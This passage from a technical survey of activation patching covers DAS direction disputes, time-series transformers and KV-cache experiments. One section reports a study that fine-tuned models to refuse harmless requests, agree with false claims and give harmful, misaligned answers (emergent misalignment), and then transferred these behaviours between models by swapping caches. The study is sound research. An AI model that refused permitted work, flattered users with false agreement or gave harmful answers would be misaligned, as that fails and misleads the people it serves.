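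They also consider another interpretation, in which the MLP really contains two position signals that cancel in normal runs, and the patch changes only one. They find this implausible because their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information. They say the range of activations a network produces need not align with the directions that later layers read, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part.

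Wu and colleagues make the point with the copying network. They split the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the direction that normally carries the signal would count as an illusion.

This figure depends on leaving the vector at its original length of 0.45. Scaling it to length 1 gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expected this to make the result worse. With scaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, because the output depends on a single direction and the connected part of every patch points along it. Without scaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. Either way, the test cannot identify the illusion in this network, so the objection still holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves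 note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even if the answer stays the same.

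Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply produce the donor's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the position signal and reproduced the main contrast, with DAS switching about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when applied to the MLP neurons. It switched 48% in the layer's attention output, less than 20% in heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, and 0% in any single head. They conclude that the signal is distributed across heads. However, a head that scores 0% could still contribute, because a patch can shift the logits without switching the answer.

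The dispute is mainly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same site. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it measures the effect of the donor's activation at that site. Patching a direction learned by DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it.

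The linear approximation behind attribution patching explains how this can happen. With Δ for d − r and g for the gradient of the output measure, it puts the effect of the whole patch at g · Δ. For a single direction v, it gives

effect of direction v ≈ (g · v)(Δ · v)

The effects of patching a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, but some can be negative. If Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and patching the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch changes the activation's second coordinate, where donor and recipient do not differ, and the perpendicular patch changes it back. If g = (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues use this construction,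 with Δ as the disconnected direction and g as the dormant one.

The usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the donor's answer, so it favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models at the final residual stream of the last token, where patching the whole activation exactly reproduces the donor's output. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole patch, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, using squared error to match the whole patch's effect, the median gap fell to 3%.

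In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, it had an effect even though the whole patch had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Much of the excess over the whole patch came from changes in attention, since 58% of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their values in the recipient run. Differences of class means mostly had effects close to that of the whole patch, even without this correction.

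They recommend reporting the effect of the whole patch beside that of every learned direction, and attributing any excess in the direction's effect to the training objective. By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect, because its effect is 46.7% and the whole patch's is −8%. But the residual-stream direction also exceeds its whole patch, at 140.7% against 123.6%, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence for it. In the copying network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole patch, so the comparison would not reveal the problem. The comparison measures how large an effect the donor's activation has, but it cannot establish whether a direction represents the variable.

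The same reasoning applies to the time-horizon ratio. Other directions can have negative effects, so a ratio of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the remaining directions contribute only 20% of what the model does with the activation.

### Building the patch from words and roles

Zhang and McCoy replaced part of the patching procedure with an explicit model of what the activation contains. They describe a sentence as a set of fillers bound to roles. In "the actor will see the student", "actor" fills the subject role, "see" the verb role and "student" the object role. With a vector f for each filler and a vector p for each role, the model of the activation is

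h ≈ W (Σ f(i) ⊗ p(i)) + b

The symbol ⊗ denotes the outer product, a table of every number in one vector multiplied by every number in the other. In the patching experiment, f had 128 numbers and p had 4, so each pair gave a table of 512 numbers. The matrix W maps the sum of these tables to a vector the size of the activation. Zhang and McCoy learned f, p, W and b by fitting the model to the activations of each layer.

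If two sentences differ only in their subject, the terms for the verb and object cancel. Changing "actor" to "linguist" should therefore change the activation by

W ((f(linguist) − f(actor)) ⊗ p(subject))

The test used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The constructed version of the patch calculates one run's activation by applying the predicted difference to the other's, instead of taking the patched value from a second run.

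The effects of constructed and ordinary patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher across layers and token positions in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The average error was at most 0.00135 on a scale where 1 typically means full restoration. Close agreement is easier because many sites have almost no effect under either method, but the constructed patches also reproduced how the effective site moves from the subject in early layers to the last token in later ones.

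The match shows that the fitted difference is enough to change these models' answers. It does not show that the models bind fillers to roles, because each test changes only the subject. A simpler model with unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" could predict the same differences. Other results from Zhang and McCoy address binding more directly. They built classifiers for subjects and objects from the same filler vectors, and these performed about as well as separately trained ones. In an exploratory test, the model also generalised to filler-role combinations left out of its training data. All the language-model tests used one sentence pattern, with 77 occupations and five verbs, so they do not show how well the account would work for ordinary text.

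## Patching timesteps of the input in time series models

Research on patching uses "time step" for four different things:

- A timestep of the input is one measurement in a series, such as a share price on one day. The model reads the whole series in one forward pass, so patching at one timestep is like patching at one token of a sentence.
- A generation step is the computation that produces one new token of text.
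- A recurrent pass is one application of a block of layers that the model applies repeatedly.
- A denoising step is one of the updates by which a diffusion model turns noise into an output. *Meltdown* (2026), for example, patches 19 activations in each of 32 blocks at each of eight denoising steps in a model of 3D shapes, which takes 4,864 patches. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) patches a video model separately at each of the first five of its 50 steps.

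An input timestep is a position in the data, while the other three are stages of the computation, where the same component runs again on the output of earlier stages.

None of these senses covers patches to a model's representation of dates or durations. Gupta and Shenk describe patching along a temporal axis, but their axis is the prompt's time horizon, and each patch acts within a single forward pass. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) similarly studies how a language model represents the value of earlier and later outcomes.

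### A classifier of recorded vowels

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched a small transformer that classifies recordings of spoken vowels. Each recording has 25 timesteps, each described by 12 numbers. The recordings come from nine men, and the model has to identify the speaker, not the vowel, as Kalnare (2025) explains in *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, the thesis behind the paper.

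The model first applies three convolutions, which mix each timestep with its neighbours, and then three transformer layers with eight heads each. It then takes the maximum of each activation coordinate across the 25 timesteps, and a final layer turns these maxima into nine probabilities. The model correctly identifies the speaker in 361 of the 370 test recordings (97.57%).

For the clean input, Kalnāre and colleagues chose a recording whose speaker the model recognised with 100.00% confidence. For the corrupted input, they chose another recording of the same man, for which the model gave him a probability of only 10.72%. They then applied restoring patches at three levels of granularity and measured the change in the probability of the correct speaker. Layers, heads and timesteps are numbered from zero.

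| Patch | Head outputs replaced | Largest effect | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in a layer | 200 | 0.89 | Layer 0 |
| One head | 25 | 0.68 | Layer 0, head 6 |
| One head at one timestep | 1 | 0.127 | Layer 0, head 7, timestep 21 |

Five of the eight heads in layer 0 could each restore the right answer alone, while heads in the later layers typically had effects below 0.20. Within head 6, timestep 16 had the largest effect, at 0.064, and timesteps 1, 21 and 23 also exceeded 0.05. About half of the timesteps had effects below 0.01, and two had slightly negative effects.

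Kalnāre and colleagues tested all 600 combinations of layer, head and timestep, and found a patch in head 7 that they would have missed by choosing the best layer, then its best head, then that head's best timestep. That narrower search would have found a patch with an effect of 0.064, half that of the patch in head 7.

They interpret the peaks in head 6 as the segments of the recording that matter most. But a head's output at timestep 16 is a weighted average of values from all 25 timesteps, because this model's attention looks both forwards and backwards. The patch shows where the head's output matters, but the information in that output may have come from elsewhere. Patching the value vector at one timestep would be a better test of the source. Even that would not isolate one measurement, because the convolutions have widths of 5, 3 and 3, so each position combines up to nine timesteps.

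### Adding up the parts

Kalnāre and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second pair of recordings, from a different speaker. The table compares the effect of patching a whole layer with the sum of the effects of patching each of its heads, and the effect of patching a whole head with the sum of the effects of patching each of its timesteps. If effects were additive, the two values in each comparison would be equal.

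| Pair | Whole | Effect of the whole | Parts | Sum of their effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Layer 0 | 0.89 | 8 heads | 3.40 |
| First | Layer 0, head 6 | 0.68 | 25 timesteps | 0.43 |
| Second | Layer 0 | 0.67 | 8 heads | 0.59 |
| Second | Layer 1 | 0.41 | 8 heads | 0.15 |
| Second | Layer 2 | 0.55 | 8 heads | 0.43 |
| Second | Layer 0, head 3 | 0.19 | 25 timesteps | 0.10 |

The sum of 3.40 cannot be a joint effect, because the probability started at 0.107 and no patch could raise it by more than 0.893. The whole-layer patch reached that limit. One possible reason for the excess is that several heads supply the same information, so restoring a second one adds little. But the limit would produce an excess even if every head supplied different information.

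Log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), have no upper limit. Head 6 raised them by 3.4, from −2.1 to 1.3. If two heads each raised them by that much and the effects added, the probability would rise by 0.88 to 0.991, almost matching the whole layer. The sum therefore cannot show how much the eight heads overlap.

The timesteps of head 6 seem to show the opposite, since patching them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kalnāre and colleagues attribute this to interactions between timesteps, but the probability scale can produce the same pattern. The patch at timestep 16 raises the log-odds by 0.54, which increases the probability by 0.064 if it starts at 0.107 but by 0.13 if it starts at 0.5. For effects of 0.064 or less from the lower starting point, each 0.01 of probability requires at least 0.084 in log-odds. The 25 separate effects add up to 0.43 in probability, so they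 total about 3.6 or more in log-odds, which is no longer less than the whole head's effect of 3.4.

In the second pair, converting to log-odds removes only part of the gap. The effects of patching layer 0's heads separately add up to 2.7, against 3.3 for the whole layer, and those of patching head 3's timesteps add up to 0.6, against 1.0 for the whole head, so some interaction remains. Kalnare suggests that a few timesteps receive most of a head's attention and influence many positions, which patching one position at a time misses. However, these patches replace the head's output, after its attention has already combined the timesteps, so any interaction between them must arise later.

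Max pooling, which keeps the highest value across timesteps, is one step that could make the effects of patching different timesteps depend on each other. Suppose a coordinate that favours the wrong speaker is 1 at two timesteps in the corrupted run and 0 at both in the clean run. Restoring only one timestep leaves the maximum at 1, while restoring both lowers it to 0, which is AND logic. If the coordinate instead favours the right speaker, and is 0 at both timesteps in the corrupted run and 1 at both in the clean run, restoring either timestep raises the maximum to 1 and restoring the other adds nothing, which is OR logic.

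### When a sixth patch makes things worse

Kalnāre and colleagues also combined the strongest single-timestep patches in the first pair, adding one at a time. The table gives each patch's effect alone and its additional effect when the patches above it are in place. The log-odds are calculated from the reported probabilities.

| Patch | Probability, alone | Probability, added | Log-odds, alone | Log-odds, added |
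|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Layer 1, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Layer 2, head 7, timestep 22 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Layer 0, head 6, timestep 16 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Layer 0, head 3, timestep 17 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The five patches together raised the probability by 0.432, which is close to the 0.421 obtained by adding their separate effects, but only by coincidence. The second and third patches lost most of their effect, probably because restoring layer 0 had already moved the later heads towards their clean values. The fifth patch's effect doubled in probability but barely changed in log-odds, so the extra gain comes from the probability scale.

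The sixth patch lowered the probability from 0.540 to 0.478, even though it ranked among the most helpful patches when tested alone. It must have interfered with the others, because the probability scale never turns a gain into a loss. Later patches raised the probability again, and it reached 0.745 with all ten applied.

The thesis includes another pair without such a drop. Its three strongest patches raise the probability by 0.225, 0.155 and 0.130 individually, a total of 0.51, but together they raise it by 0.64. Adding their changes in log-odds instead predicts 0.67, so again no special interaction is needed to explain the apparent synergy.

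### Limits of the vowel study

The paper reports only two pairs, and their results differ in more than the sums. Head 6 was the strongest in the first pair and head 3 in the second. Effects declined from layer to layer in the first pair, but in the second, layer 2 had a larger effect than layer 1. These results describe particular recordings and cannot establish a general role for any head or timestep.

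The donor and recipient are also separate recordings, so unlike the John-and-Mary sentences, they can differ at every timestep. The same man may start or finish a vowel sooner in one recording than in another. The original recordings lasted between 7 and 29 timesteps, and in the dataset each is cut or zero-padded to 25. Timestep 21 could therefore contain speech in one recording and padding in the other. A recording and a copy of it with one short stretch altered would be a better-matched pair.

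Some of the paper's labels confuse a probability with a change in probability. A chart for the second pair labels 0.67 as the probability for layer 0, but according to the text this is the increase, from 0.185 to 0.855. A heat map captioned as showing probabilities contains negative numbers. For the first pair, the thesis confirms that 0.89 is a change. If it were the patched probability, the change would be only 0.78.

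### Transplanting averages over time

The finest patch in time replaces one position in the model's sequence, but in many forecasting models each position contains several timesteps. Some experiments are coarser and change all positions together.

Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, transferred only averages over time. They took 128-day stretches of the NASDAQ-100 share index from calm periods and from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020. Let x(t) be one coordinate of the recipient's activation at position t, with mean m and standard deviation s over all positions. If the donor's mean and standard deviation are m\* and s\*, then

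patched x(t) = m\* + s\* (x(t) − m)/s

The recipient keeps its pattern over time but takes on the donor's average level and spread. Sanyal and colleagues applied this transfer to every coordinate after layer 8 of two forecasting models, Toto and Chronos. Statistics from a crash made the models forecast a fall after a calm period, and statistics from a calm period reduced the fall they forecast after a crash. Statistics from the 2000 crash produced steeper forecast declines than those from 2008, and those from 2020 produced milder ones.

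In Toto, however, this patch comes close to replacing the whole residual stream rather than just transferring averages. The model groups 64 days into each position, so a 128-day input has only two positions, and with two positions the formula always returns the donor's two values, in one order or the other. Suppose the recipient's values are (1, 3), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the donor's are (10, 4), with mean 7 and standard deviation 3. The patched values are then (4, 10), which are the donor's values in reverse order. Chronos gives each day its own position, so its similar results are better evidence that averages are enough.

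Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a graded concept of a market crash. As evidence, they show that more severe artificial crashes produced steeper forecast declines. But their severity setting increases the downward drift, the volatility, and the size and frequency of sudden falls together, so the models could be responding to the downward trend alone. The method also cannot show which days matter, because the mean and standard deviation of the donor's activations do not depend on their order.

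### Restoring whole components in forecasting models

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) patches whole components of PatchTST, a forecasting transformer that puts 16 timesteps into each position. Kim and Kim corrupted each 336-step input by cutting it into 21 chunks and shuffling them. They then restored the clean output of the first layer's attention or MLP at every position and measured how much of the added forecasting error disappeared. The table gives the mean squared errors for five of the eight datasets. The ETT datasets come from electrical transformers.

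| Dataset | Error added by shuffling | Recovered by attention | Recovered by MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.129 | 0.229 | 0.473 |
| ETTm2 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| ETTh1 | 0.637 | 0.007 | 0.202 |
| Electricity | 0.691 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| Weather | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.030 |

Restoring the MLP recovered more than restoring attention on seven of the eight datasets, but the comparison favours the MLP. In the clean run, the MLP computes its output from a residual stream that already includes the clean attention output, so restoring the MLP also restores some of attention's contribution. Kim and Kim therefore treat only the attention results as informative.

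Kim and Kim compare these results with probes that measure whether attention makes properties such as volatility easier to read from the activations. Measured in absolute error, attention recovered at most 0.022 on the four datasets where the probes found almost no contribution, and at least 0.036 on the other four. They acknowledge that the two methods agree only when recovery is measured this way. As a share of the added error, attention recovered 22% on ETTm2, where the probes found almost nothing, but only 8% on Electricity, where they found a contribution.

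The number of timesteps in each position also affects the result. When Kim and Kim trained PatchTST with one timestep per position, attention's recovery on ETTh1 rose from 0.007 to 0.065, although the MLP still recovered more. The MLP can directly compare 16 timesteps within a position, but when each position holds only one, attention must first bring them together.

Every patch in this experiment covers the full series, so the results can show that a component matters but not at which timesteps. Kim and Kim suggest patching individual heads and paths as the next step.

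Replacing the residual stream at every position reveals even less. In *Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model*, Nagabhushan (2026) disrupted TimesFM 2.5's electricity forecasts with small adversarial changes to the input. Restoring the residual stream had close to its maximum effect at nearly every layer, but this result is guaranteed if the patch covers all positions. Restoring MLP outputs had a broad peak in effect in the upper middle layers, which is better evidence about where the model processes the disrupted information.

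## Patching while a model generates text

When the input is a recorded series or a finished sentence, a patch acts within one forward pass. When a model generates text, it runs once for each new token, and each run reads what earlier runs stored. A patch can therefore affect later text by changing the token the model picks, the stored values, or both.

### What a generation step leaves behind

In the running example, the model first processes all 14 tokens of the prompt together and samples the next one, say "Mary". At the next generation step, it processes only "Mary", as token 15. The heads at that position also use the keys and values of the first 14 tokens, which the model has kept in the KV cache. The model then adds the keys and values of "Mary" to the cache.

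Later tokens cannot change existing cache entries, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this by induction over the layers.

Patching the residual stream after layer l at one generation step changes the prediction at that step and the keys and values that the layers above l store for that position. Layers up to l have already computed their keys and values, so those stay the same. A patch after the last layer therefore does not change the cache, and can affect later text only through the chosen token.

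*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates the route through the cache. It edits the output of the layer 29 MLP just before the model writes a number, then removes the edit. The first digit is 1 with or without the edit, so both runs process the same token next. Their caches differ only in layers 30 to 35, at the position of the edit, and this difference still changes the model's preference for the second digit.

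Patching the state after layer l leaves the cached values in layers up to l unchanged. At the next step, the state after layer l depends only on those values and the new token, so the patch can affect it only by changing that token. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed the residual stream after a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B towards the state typical of another persona at every step. By the next step, the state had moved back by 98% to 100% of the push, in nearly the opposite direction. The model computes the layer's state afresh for each token, so there is no earlier state to restore, although the paper describes the change as a restoring force.

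Experiments on generated text use three forms of patch:

| Patch | Values replaced | Routes to later text |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A component's output at one generation step | The token chosen at that step, and the keys and values stored in later layers |
| Window | The same component's output at several successive steps | The same routes, at every step in the window |
| Cache | Stored keys and values of earlier tokens | Attention from later tokens |

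### When the two runs have written different words

Two runs on the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" might continue differently, one with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and the other with "Yangon". At the next step, each run's residual stream starts from the embedding of the word just generated. Copying the residual stream from one run to the other at that step transfers the word's identity along with anything else the stream contains. In an early layer, the patch is nearly the same as swapping the words.

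When we patch an activation for "Naypyidaw" into a recipient run at the token "Yangon", the lower layers still hold keys and values for "Yangon", while the layers above the patch hold keys and values for "Naypyidaw". Later tokens read a mixture of the two, so patching is not quite the same as swapping the tokens.

A forced continuation, also known as teacher forcing, removes this problem. The experimenter feeds both runs the same text, regardless of what each would have sampled, and compares their predictions at each position. Any difference between the runs then comes from their earlier context or their weights. However, one of the runs might never have produced that text on its own, so its predictions may be weak evidence of how it would behave when generating its own text.

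*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies models that can use a row of meaningless dots to carry out hidden computation before they answer. For 409 pairs of problems, it copies the cache at 100 dots from one problem to the other. The dots are the same in both problems, so the patch cannot transfer a word. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases but became the donor problem's answer in only 6.4%. The cached values clearly affect the answer, but most of the changes were disruptions, and counting every change as a transfer would have overstated the transfer rate about fivefold.

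Sun and colleagues' main experiment shows the difficulty with free-running donors. After every step, they overwrote the cache of a run in which Llama played a deadpan nurse with the cache of a run in which it played an anxious coding graduate. The donor had written its own answer, so its cache contained the graduate's words as well as the persona. Overwriting all layers produced 24.8 phrases typical of the graduate per 100 words, but also loops such as "three months, three months, three months", possibly because each overwrite also removes what the recipient has written so far. Overwriting only layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 such phrases per 100 words with less repetition, but overwriting only layers 21 to 31 produced the most repetition.

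In a control where both runs received identical tokens, the patch still moved the recipient's hidden state towards the graduate's. The persona therefore affects the cache even when the tokens are the same, but this control measured only the hidden state. All these results come from one pair of personas and one user message, with ten samples per condition.

The same text can produce different caches. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compares a cache built token by token with one built in a single pass. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but with low-precision arithmetic, the text generated afterward diverged for 166 of 200 passages. Swapping the caches in both directions for a subset of 32 passages showed that the divergence followed the cache. Experimenters should therefore build donor and recipient caches the same way, or rounding alone may change the text.

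### Swapping caches between a base model and its fine-tuned version

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used cache patches to find out how fine-tuning changes behaviour. A fine-tuned model might process the prompt differently from the original model, or process it similarly but choose its words differently. To distinguish these possibilities, they had one model generate its answer using keys and values cached by the other.

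They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each model learned 12 behaviours separately, in three groups:

- Conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only a number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with false claims, and giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. The spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training topic is known as emergent misalignment.
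- Capabilities: extracting records in a fixed format, parsing English requests into a formal notation, and writing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

The patch covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and the answer. In the widest version, the recipient model generated each token and then used the keys and values that the donor model computed for it. Both models therefore processed the same text throughout, unlike in the persona experiment. Each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

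With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model generally adopted the conventions, and it substantially adopted the dispositions when the patch covered at least the whole prompt. For example, base Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers by itself, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when the patch covered prompt and answer with the cache from a version trained on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave them 7.2% of the time. Capabilities mostly failed to transfer, though pronunciation had some success.

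In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned model mostly lost its conventions and dispositions when it wrote over the base model's cache, and mostly kept its capabilities. Loos and Eberle combine the two directions in a four-way table:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not need its own cache |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache is enough for the base model | **Cache:** German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, agreement with false claims, and reasoning in the Qwen models | **Either cache or weights:** reasoning in Llama |
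| Its cache is not enough for the base model | **Cache and weights together:** misalignment in the Qwen models when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | **Weights:** record extraction, parsing and pronunciation |

"Weights" here means the fine-tuned weights used during generation, since the fine-tuned weights also computed the cache. The two directions correspond to restoring and disrupting patches, and two of the cells match the toy networks with two inputs. The cache and the weights form an OR network if either alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and an AND network if both are needed. Swapping in only one direction could not distinguish these cases from the others.

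The table simplifies some results. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lowercase behaviour transferred only partly in either direction, reaching about 48% in the base model. Record extraction and parsing got worse when the base model's cache also covered the answer, but this does not show that the cache carries these abilities. In parsing, the patched models fell into repetitive loops in 17% of answers for Qwen2.5, 34% for Llama and 41% for Qwen3.5, so part of the loss comes from damage to the text. Loops were largely absent elsewhere.

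A behaviour's category in the table also depends on how strongly the experimenter trained it. After LoRA training at the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B lost its German habit when it used the base model's cache, but it still gave 64% of its answers in German after training at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2 × 10⁻⁴. The fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German at all these rates, so the higher rates moved the habit from "cache" to "either". When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned model answered in German 97% of the time with the base cache, while its own cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time, which moved the habit most of the way to "weights". Capabilities stayed in the same categories at higher LoRA rates.

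### The positions that carry the behaviour

To see which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle extended the cache patch one token at a time, from the start of the prompt into the answer. They forced the donor model's answer on all the models and compared the patched model's predictions with those of the unpatched base and fine-tuned models. Let D(base) and D(tuned) be the average KL divergence of the patched predictions from each. After a patch of the first k tokens, the score is

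s(k) = D(base) / (D(base) + D(tuned))

The score is 0 if the patched model's predictions match the base model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's. If their divergence is 0.3 from the base model's predictions and 0.1 from the fine-tuned model's, the score is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the divergences are 3 and 1, so a high score does not guarantee that the patched model is close to the fine-tuned one.

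In Qwen2.5-7B, the score for several behaviours rose early, at the markers between conversation turns and at the model's name in the system prompt. The user's question generally added little. The markers between the question and the answer, especially the last prompt token, then caused another rise, which was moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions. This fits the finding that leaving out the last prompt token can greatly weaken the transfer of a disposition.

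Qwen3.5-4B had no system prompt in these tests. When given the fine-tuned model's cache for everything up to the end of the question, the base model scored only 0.02 to 0.17 on conventions and dispositions. Almost all of the change came at the few fixed tokens just before the answer. In all three models, the pivotal tokens were the same in every training example, which suggests that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at tokens that are always present.

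The size of the jump at each token depends on the order of the sweep. If two tokens carry the same instruction to answer in German, patching the earlier one produces the jump and patching the later one adds nothing. A sweep from the end of the prompt could give the opposite result. Forcing the answer also changes what the score measures. After a few forced German words, the base model would probably continue in German anyway, so much of the score may reflect smaller differences in wording.

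### Right and wrong answers from one prompt

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, patched individual steps to study how a model comes to give a false answer. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 prompts, including the Myanmar prompt, led to at least two correct and two false answers.

On eight of these prompts, Akarlar replaced the residual stream at one layer and step of one run with its value from another run. A correcting patch puts a state from a correct run into a false one, and a corrupting patch does the reverse. Step 0 is the pass over the prompt, so step 1 processes the first generated token. Each combination of layer and step had 24 trials.

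At step 1, the best correcting patch, at layer 24, worked in 33.3% of trials, and the best corrupting patch, at layer 20, worked in 87.5%. The averages over all 28 layers were 16.0% for correction and 68.5% for corruption. Patching layer 20 for four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers are like a deep basin, which a model enters easily but can leave only with sustained intervention.

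The comparison lacks a control for corruption. When Akarlar resampled the eight tested prompts without a patch, only 10.4% of answers were correct, and the rest were false or unclassifiable. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of the original samples were false and 32% correct, which suggests that those eight produce false answers more often than the others. The corruption rate of 68.5% might therefore be little higher than the rate of false answers without a patch. Both of Akarlar's patched controls begin with a false run, and the unpatched baseline starts from the prompt. The missing control would continue a correct run without a patch, or with a state from another correct run, and count how often the answer turned false.

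The three sweeps also measured the same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, with quite different results:

| Sweep | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Over layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Over steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Over windows | 12.5% | 58.3% |

The headline figure of 87.5% is thus the highest of three measurements. The apparent benefit of a longer window depends on using the lowest measurement, 12.5%, as the baseline. With a baseline of 29.2%, the increase to 33.3% is one more success in 24 trials.

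Choosing the best layer inflates the figures further. If every layer had the same true rate, chance alone would give the 28 measured rates a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for correction and 9 for corruption, close to the 6.5 and 9.1 that Akarlar reports. If the true correction rate were 16% at every layer and trials were independent, at least one layer would reach 33.3% about 55% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to single out layer 20 or 24.

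A larger sample would not solve the problem of word identity. The two runs share their prompt and weights, so their states are identical at step 0, and every difference at step 1 follows from the first sampled token. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of this divergence. A patch at step 1 therefore cannot reveal a hidden commitment to a false answer separate from the token already generated. Replacing that token in the text, without patching anything, would show how much of the effect comes from the token alone.

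### Choosing a position in a long answer

Most patching experiments measure the score of a single next token, but a translated sentence has many. In their study of translation heads, Lasnier and colleagues had to decide at which token of the answer to patch. They fed the correct translation y to the model after both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and compared the two predictions at each token i. They then chose

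i\* = the position i with the largest D(clean prediction, corrupted prediction)

where D is the KL divergence and both predictions follow the same words of y before i. They patched each head there, using its average value over clean prompts, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token at i\*.

One option is to patch at the token where the two runs disagree most, which may not be the first token where they differ. Another is to let both runs generate freely and patch at the first difference. The text before that token is then identical without any forcing, but the difference may be trivial, such as "a" instead of "the". The point of greatest disagreement is more likely to concern the property under study, but it can come after words that neither run would have written.

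Either method tests only one position, but a head may matter elsewhere in the sentence. Lasnier and colleagues therefore added the average outputs of the selected heads at every generation step, using a prompt that did not mention translation. With about 1% of the heads selected for the target language and 1% for the meaning, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction.

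### Putting written reasoning into a direct answer

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested what a single token of this reasoning contains. They ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied the residual stream at one reasoning token into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last prompt position, and let the model continue.

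Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% when reasoning in writing first. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including all but six of those on which the written reasoning had failed. But each problem had many chances to succeed, since patching a typical 179-token chain at every other layer gives nearly 3,000 patches. A single patch led to the right answer between 18.2% and 32.7% of the time, depending on the layer.

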